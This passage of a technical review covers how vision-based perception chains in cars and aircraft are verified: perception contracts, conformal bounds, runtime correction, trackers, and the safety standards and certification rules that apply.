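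Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that a model with one image per state omits the environmental changes that make verification hard. Their generator, or world model, has a few inputs for physical quantities such as lighting, each with its own range. This gives a more useful guarantee than a one-image model for a car that drives at different times of day, although it still covers only the conditions that the designers included.

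Akinwande and colleagues settled the entire state space of an emergency braking benchmark using an existing GAN. The best earlier verifier had left 38% of it unsettled. On the colour version, using their own world model, they settled more than 80%. A state counts as settled if the verifier either proves it safe or finds a failure, so neither of their figures is the share of states proved safe.

A proof of this kind applies to a real car only to the extent that the generated images match real ones. In the braking tests by Geng, Li and colleagues, runs with generated images differed from runs with camera images by an average of 4.45% of the state range, and the certificates include no margin for this difference. The camera images also came from a simulator, so the 4.45% does not include the difference between simulation and the road.

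### What a perception contract requires

A perception contract avoids the need to model images. For every true state x, it gives a set M(x) of perception outputs that it allows. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the actual output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any outputs that the contract allows, the system still meets its safety requirement.

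The system is safe if both correctness and conformance hold. Engineers can prove correctness from the control program and the equations of motion, because it doesn't involve images. Conformance depends on how the network responds to real images, so they usually test it on samples.

Li and colleagues fit a contract to data on the perception system. They contrast this with work by Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and others, who start with the safety requirement and calculate the weakest assumption about perception that would satisfy it, without examining the network.

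### Working backwards from the stopping distance

A braking example shows how to derive a contract from what the car needs. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian in its lane and can brake at 6 m/s². Its camera records 30 frames per second, and the design allows 16 frames to confirm a track.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 15² / (2 × 6) | 18.75 |
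| Delay before the brakes act | 0.3 × 15 | 4.50 |
| Confirming the track | 16 / 30 × 15 | 8.00 |
| Total | | 31.25 |

The tracker has to confirm the pedestrian while the car covers the stretch from 31.25 to 23.25 metres. If the tracker needs six consecutive detections, the contract can be:

*From 31.25 metres on, every window of 16 frames contains six consecutive detections that the tracker matches to the same object.*

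Whether the car brakes in time depends only on the first window. Applying the same requirement to later windows keeps the tracker from dropping the track during braking, because it rules out gaps of more than five frames. An engineer could write the contract in one of the temporal logics for perception and check it on recorded drives.

A per-frame detection rate can't replace this contract. A detector that misses every sixth frame has a rate of 83% but violates the contract, while one that alternates six detections with five misses satisfies it with a rate of only 55%. At a rate of 99%, about 1 window in 2,800 fails if the misses are independent, but about 1 in 170 fails if they come in runs averaging ten frames.

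Pixel-level robustness is yet another property. Proving it separately for each of the 16 frames would not show that the tracker can match the boxes to each other. It would also prove more than necessary about individual detections, since the contract allows up to ten misses in a window.

That tolerance means the contract has to start farther away. If the design allowed only six frames for confirmation, the contract would start at 26.25 metres instead of 31.25, but a single miss would break the contract. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would have to start at 40.6 metres.

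The boxes also have to give roughly the right distance. Suppose the planner brakes as late as possible, at an estimated 23.25 metres, and the system overestimates distances by 10%. The car then starts braking at 21.1 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 5 m/s. If the contract limits the error to 10% either way, the planner can compensate by braking at an estimated 25.6 metres, but it will sometimes brake when the pedestrian is still 28.4 metres away. A looser contract is easier for the detector to meet but makes the car more cautious. With an error limit of 20%, the car will sometimes brake when the pedestrian is still 34.9 metres away.

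The contract also needs a clause for false detections. Without one, a detector that reported a pedestrian in the same place in every frame could satisfy the contract on an empty road.

### Contracts for landing and drone racing

Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft landing. A network locates key points on the runway, and a standard geometric calculation derives the aircraft's pose from them. Over the last 2.3 kilometres, the aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking regions.

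Their algorithm samples images under different lighting and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the pose estimates. It then uses reachability analysis to check whether the aircraft would stay within the regions. If not, it divides the starting positions into smaller sets, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors and repeats the process. After 12 rounds, it produced a contract that it could prove correct for the remaining conditions.

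About 40,000 samples supported a conformance of at least 90%, with 99.9% confidence, but the safety proof assumes 100%. In 30 simulated landings with about 30,000 pose estimates, roughly 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract, so the proof didn't strictly apply to these landings. All 30 still met the requirement, although one left the set of states that the analysis had calculated.

The confidence calculation also wrongly assumes that the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, when the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. The 30 landings are a better check because their data were new, and 98.6% of their estimates conformed to the contract.

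The method was good at finding dangerous conditions. In the lighting it had excluded, 8 of 10 simulated landings failed. One excluded region had nearly normal overall brightness, but sun glare hid the key points.

In a second study, a drone flew through gates using a particle filter, which estimates the drone's position from the current image and earlier ones. The contract covered only about 72% of the samples. All 20 simulated flights in the approved conditions were safe, and 19 of the 20 in other conditions failed. Because the filter's error depends on earlier images, Li and colleagues sampled along the planned flight path. A tracker poses the same problem because its output in a given state depends on how the car got there.

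### Bounds for a whole run

Conformance is often measured one output at a time, but a safety proof requires every output in a run to stay within the contract. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies conformal prediction to entire runs. The same method also provides margins for single-frame boxes.

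In the simplest version, an engineer records the largest perception error in each run and chooses a bound that the next run will meet with at least 95% probability. The errors within a run may be correlated in any way, because each run counts as one observation. This method needs at least 19 runs, while setting a separate bound for each of 90 time steps and adding up the risks would need at least 1,799.

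Geng, Waite and colleagues divide the state space into regions and give each its own bound, because a single bound would be too loose where perception works well. They split the permitted 5% risk among the regions. Reachability analysis then uses the bound for whichever region the system is in.

The tests used two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car builds up momentum to climb a hill. Here, a network estimates the car's position from an image. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 LiDAR distance measurements, a network and a particle filter.

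| System | Result with bounds by region | Result with bounds by time step |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, total width of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car, computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car, guaranteed distance from the walls | 21.1 cm | 20.0 cm |
| Racing car, computing time | 211 hours | 198 hours |

The gain is clear for Mountain Car but small for the racing car. Both methods give a 95% guarantee for a complete run, including the controller, which is more important for verification. The guarantee holds only if new runs use the same controller under the same conditions, because a different controller would lead the car into different states and produce different images.

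### If the contract fails on the road

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, raise the main objection to contracts. Vision systems are sensitive to changes in their surroundings, so the assumptions behind a proof may no longer hold in a new environment. The proof would still be valid under those assumptions, but it would no longer apply to the car.

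One approach is to respond to uncertainty while the system operates. A monitor can't directly check whether perception conforms to its contract, because it has no access to the true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead use the contract to estimate, for each perception output, the set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true state.

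The researchers tested this on lane keeping and adaptive cruise control in CARLA. YOLOv8n, a small YOLO detector, finds the car ahead, a depth camera helps measure its distance, and a second network finds the lane. The 54 scenarios combine three roads, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately extreme.

| Perception | Safe scenarios |
|---|---|
| True positions from the simulator | 54 of 54 |
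| The two networks | 9 of 54 |
| The two networks with the correction | 42 of 54 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened their driving time by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of the contract, in which the estimated set did not contain the true state. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one steering controller, but only 6 of 15 with another.

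The theorem behind the method requires the set to always contain the true state. On data not used for training, it did so 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, one would occur about every 11 outputs.

Missed objects are especially difficult for this approach. If the detector sometimes misses a car 20 metres ahead, an empty output could mean a clear road or a missed car. A system that assumed the worst would brake on every empty road. A contract over many frames handles this better, because a long run of misses is much rarer than a single one.

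Another reply is to choose conservative bounds. A larger M(x) covers more errors but makes the car more cautious, as in the example with distance errors of 10% and 20%. If M(x) grows too large, the engineer can no longer prove correctness. Extra margin also doesn't protect against kinds of error missing from the data, such as the detector never finding a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

Peper and colleagues propose measuring how well the assumptions fit a new environment. They first use data from the original environment to set ranges for the probabilities of perception errors, and calculate the highest probability of an unsafe run that those ranges allow. They then use data from the new environment to estimate how likely its error probabilities are to fall within the same ranges. The result combines two probabilities, for example 90% certainty that at least 95% of runs are safe. They tested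 the method on a synthetic task and Mountain Car. It could help a company decide whether to operate in a new city, but it could not protect a car from conditions missing from the data, such as fog.

Proof could also replace some of the testing. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify that the errors of all key points in an image stay within a joint limit, which an engineer can derive from the needs of the next stage. Checking each point separately would require stricter limits, because it ignores which combinations of errors are harmless. The method is sound, but it covers only one image and mixtures of that image with chosen altered versions, which is far less than a whole approach to a runway.

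*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) reduces how much of the perception output must be correct. The method finds detections that the planner's current action depends on and places where one unseen object would change that action. It checks those parts of the image more closely and repeats the search if the action changes. Once the action is stable, a theorem shows that checking the rest of the image would not change it. The theorem covers planners that brake for whichever object requires the most braking, and planners that judge each possible trajectory by the object that counts most against it. The theorem assumes that the closer check is correct.

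### The missing tracker

None of these proofs covers a complete chain with a multi-object detector, NMS and a tracker.

| Work | How the image leads to an action or estimate | Multi-object detector with NMS and tracking? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Key points on a runway give a pose; a particle filter locates a drone | No |
| Miao and colleagues | YOLOv8n and a lane network give distances and angles | A real detector, but only one car ahead and no tracker described |
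| Geng, Waite and colleagues | Networks estimate a position or the deviation from a path | No |
| Geng, Li and colleagues | A small network turns the image into a control command | No |
| Akinwande and colleagues | A network turns the image into a control command | No |
| Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff | Geometry gives a pose, without control | No |
| Luo and Liu | A network locates key points, without control | No |

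Trackers depend on data association, the step that matches detections to tracks. A literature search found no closed-loop proof that includes it.

The number of possible matches is one likely reason. Five detections can be paired with five tracks in 120 ways, which gives more than 10³³ sequences over 16 frames. Reachability analysis has to follow every sequence it can't rule out. The analysis of the racing car had a milder form of this problem, because the car's controller always steered fully left or fully right. Whenever the analysis could not determine which, it had to follow both.

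Geng, Waite and colleagues kept the analysis manageable by merging branches with similar positions. Lowering the limit from 300 branches to 25 cut the analysis time from 212 hours to 49, but it also reduced the guaranteed distance to the walls from 21 centimetres to 9. Merging is harder to apply to a tracker, because there is no average between "this detection belongs to track 1" and "this detection belongs to track 2".

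The problem is much smaller when objects are far apart. Suppose a contract limits how far each box can be from the real pedestrian, and no detection of one pedestrian can overlap the predicted box of another enough to match. Then detections can be paired with tracks in only one way. Apart from estimating positions, the tracker only has to count hits and misses for each pedestrian. If it confirms a track after 6 consecutive hits and deletes it after 60 misses, each counter has 66 possible states, which a verifier could check one by one.

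In a crowd, this separation does not exist. Engineers can still test the whole chain as a black box and record whether each approach to a pedestrian met the 16-frame contract. If about 3,000 independent approaches produce no failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, as long as future approaches happen under the same conditions.

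## What do standards and regulators ask to be verified?

Without a proof for the whole chain, a manufacturer has to argue from partial evidence, and standards and regulators influence which parts of the chain that evidence must cover. Some documents cover only the chain up to the neural network's output. Others start from the risk of a crash, and the developer has to work backwards through fusion, tracking, NMS and the confidence threshold.

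### The network on its own

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, comes closest to the proofs about single images. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and it covers four kinds of property:

- **Stability:** the output stays the same, or within a stated limit, for every input in a chosen domain. Local robustness is an example.
- **Sensitivity:** how strongly the output varies when the inputs change.
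- **Relevance:** how much each input contributes to the output.
- **Reachability:** which states a system can reach over several steps when the network acts in a given environment.

A developer could treat the detector and non-maximum suppression (NMS) as one function and prove that it is stable, but the definition of stability applies equally to the raw candidate boxes. Reachability is more closely related to the braking decision, but it requires a model of the environment, which is the main difficulty with cameras.

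The standard provides a method, and the user chooses the domain and the limit. A proof for white noise of a tenth of a brightness step and a proof for a large change in brightness are both stability results, so a reader learns little about a detector from the term "stability" alone.

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat may be running as designed. The software in the Tempe crash was also running as designed when it discarded an object's history whenever the object's class changed. Post-processing, tracking and fusion fall within the standard's scope because it covers the risk from the vehicle's behaviour.

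ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses AI in road vehicles more specifically. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle system that contains it. Whether NMS or the tracker belongs to the AI system depends on how the developers divide the architecture, but they have to account for both either way.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, has the widest scope. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must cover perception, machine learning, prediction and planning. The standard sets no pass mark for a detector. Under all three documents, a robustness proof can support the safety argument, but the developer must explain how the proven robustness reduces risk on the road.

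### The model and its constituent in aviation

Conventional aviation software must be traceable to written requirements, and tests must exercise all of its code. These rules suit neural networks poorly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree. EASA therefore adds "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training and the performance of the trained model.

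EASA applies it to the "AI/ML constituent", a part of the system that contains the trained model. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that developers must define the constituent's operating conditions in more detail than those of the whole system, and trace one set to the other. In the braking example, a requirement to detect pedestrians within 31.25 metres would become a requirement to detect pedestrians at least 128 pixels tall. But the requirement for six consecutive detections cannot be expressed as a range of image conditions, so it has to remain a requirement on sequences.

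In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues show the same division in a diagram of the development process, with conventional assurance at the system level and learning assurance at the AI level. Their robustness work tests whether a model's performance stays stable when inputs are noisy or corrupted, so it belongs to the AI level. The project's three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, inspection of aircraft for damage, and collision avoidance with tables of numbers as input. None required a tracker for camera detections.

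The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models plus "the ML data processing required for their execution".

Resizing the image clearly fits this definition. A tracker probably doesn't, since the detector can run without one. NMS is borderline because the network can run without it but its raw output would be of little use. If the constituent includes NMS, its performance requirements apply to the surviving boxes, and a proof about candidate boxes is not enough. If the constituent excludes NMS, developers can verify NMS as conventional software. But even correct NMS code will delete a good box when a worse overlapping box scores higher, so someone has to assess the network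 and NMS together at the next level up.

### Where the aviation rules stand

None of the new European rules was final when last reported. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024, covering AI that assists people or cooperates with them (EASA, 2026). A proposed Issue 3 followed in June 2026 and adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

EASA's formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing general specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, until then, EASA handles early applications through special conditions based on the concept paper.

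The joint standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases is due in mid-2027.

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early agreement on how to certify a neural network for a Collins Aerospace tool that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. A failure of this tool would have only minor effects, so the agreement sets no precedent for a detector that could cause a collision by missing an object.

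### One network for images, ordinary software for time

*CoDANN II*, the report by Cima and colleagues, uses a camera system that detects other aircraft to show how a detector could fit into such a framework. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes at least 54 tiles for the stated image size. The neural network processes the tiles and returns boxes with classes and confidence scores.

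Conventional software then applies NMS if the network needs it and does everything that involves time, including correcting for the aircraft's own movement and linking the boxes into tracks. Each confirmed track includes a position, a size, a time to collision and a label that shows the next system whether the latest position was measured or extrapolated across a gap in detections.

Cima and colleagues know that trackers can also be learned, but they limit machine learning to single images because this makes the safety analysis easier. A robustness proof then has a clear scope, the network's response to one tile, but it doesn't cover an aircraft that lies across two tiles and produces a partial box in each.

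Aviation assigns development assurance levels from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for parts with no effect on safety. A higher level requires more rigorous development and verification. Cima and colleagues argue that the network, the tracker and a monitor that detects unfamiliar images should jointly receive a high level, and that adding a separate safety monitor should not lower it.

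### Can a trusted monitor replace trust in the detector?

ASTM F3269-17 is a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft. As Cima and colleagues describe it, a trusted monitor watches a complex function that has not undergone the same assurance. If the monitor detects danger, a switch transfers control to a simple, trusted recovery function. In one of the document's examples, the complex function is a human pilot, and the recovery function keeps the aircraft from flying into the ground.

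This design lets engineers verify only the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are small programs. If these work, the aircraft stays safe whatever the network does. Cima and colleagues cite a system that uses a neural network to taxi along a runway's centreline. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the line, or if a conventional vision algorithm's output differs greatly from the network's.

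They accept that this design can work for taxiing, but raise several objections to it as a general solution:

- **Recovery may not be simple.** A taxiing aircraft can brake, but standing still on a runway or a motorway may be dangerous.
- **The monitor may be as complex as the detector.** To notice that a detector has missed another aircraft, the monitor would have to find that aircraft itself.
- **The switch adds new ways to fail.** Cima and colleagues compare this to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which maintenance and safety testing triggered.
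- **Detecting failures does not make the function work.** Even with a perfect monitor, the detector could fail so often that the aircraft was of no use.

The objection about complexity matters most for detectors, but it is weaker if the monitor has an easier task than the detector. For example, Autoware's emergency stop for unclassified LiDAR points only has to detect that something solid is in the way, not recognise it as a pedestrian. Unlike an aeroplane in flight, a car can also stop. The case for a simple monitor is therefore stronger on the road than in *CoDANN II*'s example.

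The disagreement is also narrow, because Cima and colleagues consider a monitor for unfamiliar images essential and dispute only whether it justifies less assurance for the network. They leave open whether future work could justify giving the monitor some credit. At the time of their report, EASA did not recognise ASTM F3269-17 as an acceptable means of compliance. ASTM has since revised that edition.

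### Which failures count

A safety assessment starts from the ways a function can fail. Cima and colleagues list these failures for two versions of the traffic detector, one that informs a pilot and one that informs a fully autonomous flight control system. A "threat" here is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure of detection and tracking | Pilot informed | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
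| Lost, system reports it, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Lost, system reports it, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Lost, not reported, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Lost, not reported, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading output, not noticed | Major or hazardous | Catastrophic |

No entry concerns a missed box or a single frame. A detector that persistently misses an approaching aircraft most closely matches the entry for unreported loss with a threat present, since a detector normally gives no warning about an object it hasn't found. A false detection can be just as serious, because in the autonomous version it could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground.

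These classifications conflict with the limits on early approvals. The draft joint standard applies only up to level C, which normally corresponds to major failures, and only to models that stop learning before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first also exclude machine learning parts at levels A and B, and will not accept a lower level merely because the part belongs to a larger system. By the usual correspondence, even the version that only informs a pilot would need level B for its worst failures. *CoDANN II* may include an architecture that avoids this problem, but its public version omits the assigned levels.

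### From one frame to the safety target

The table compares what each document covers with what a developer would have to add to a robustness proof for single images.

| Document | Thresholds and NMS | Tracking and fusion | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | If the user includes them | If the user models them | A justified domain and limit |
| ISO 21448 | Included | Included | Acceptable risk from the remaining errors in traffic |
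| ISO/PAS 8800 | Depends on the architecture | Depends on the architecture | A link to the vehicle's safety requirements |
| UL 4600 | Included | Included | A safety case for the whole vehicle |
| EASA's guidance | In the constituent or the system around it | Mainly at system level | Performance across the operating conditions and a link to the safety assessment |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, draft | Unclear for NMS | Normally outside the constituent | Conventional assurance for the rest of the system |
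| *CoDANN II* | Included | Tracking included, fusion with other traffic data outside | Failure rates for complete tracks |
| ASTM F3269-17 | In the untrusted function | In the untrusted function | Proof of the monitor, switch and recovery |

For a detector followed by a tracker, a developer could build up the evidence in this order:

1. Show that the result holds for the exported network on the vehicle's own hardware, including its method of selecting boxes.
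2. Measure how often it holds across the declared operating conditions, with separate figures for difficult ones such as fog.
3. Use recorded sequences to measure how long the remaining failures last.
4. Verify that the tracker confirms and keeps a track despite such failures.
5. Show that the remaining lost tracks and false tracks are rare enough for the severity of their effects.

The miss rate that a safety limit allows depends strongly on how long misses last. A common limit for hazardous failures in aviation is one per ten million flight hours. Suppose a detector runs at six frames per second, the tracker deletes a track after ten consecutive misses, and every track lost this way counts as a hazardous failure. If misses are independent, the detector can miss the object in about 7% of frames and still meet the limit. If 90% of misses are followed by another, it can miss the object in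 only about one frame in 8 billion.

Testing alone could hardly confirm that the system meets the limit, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million flight hours without a failure. Learning assurance is not enough by itself either, because its statistical guarantees, as Cima and colleagues set them out, assume images drawn independently from the operating conditions, and consecutive frames of one approach are closely related. A developer would therefore need to sample whole approaches and give a physical reason why long runs of misses should be rare or why another sensor would detect the object during them.
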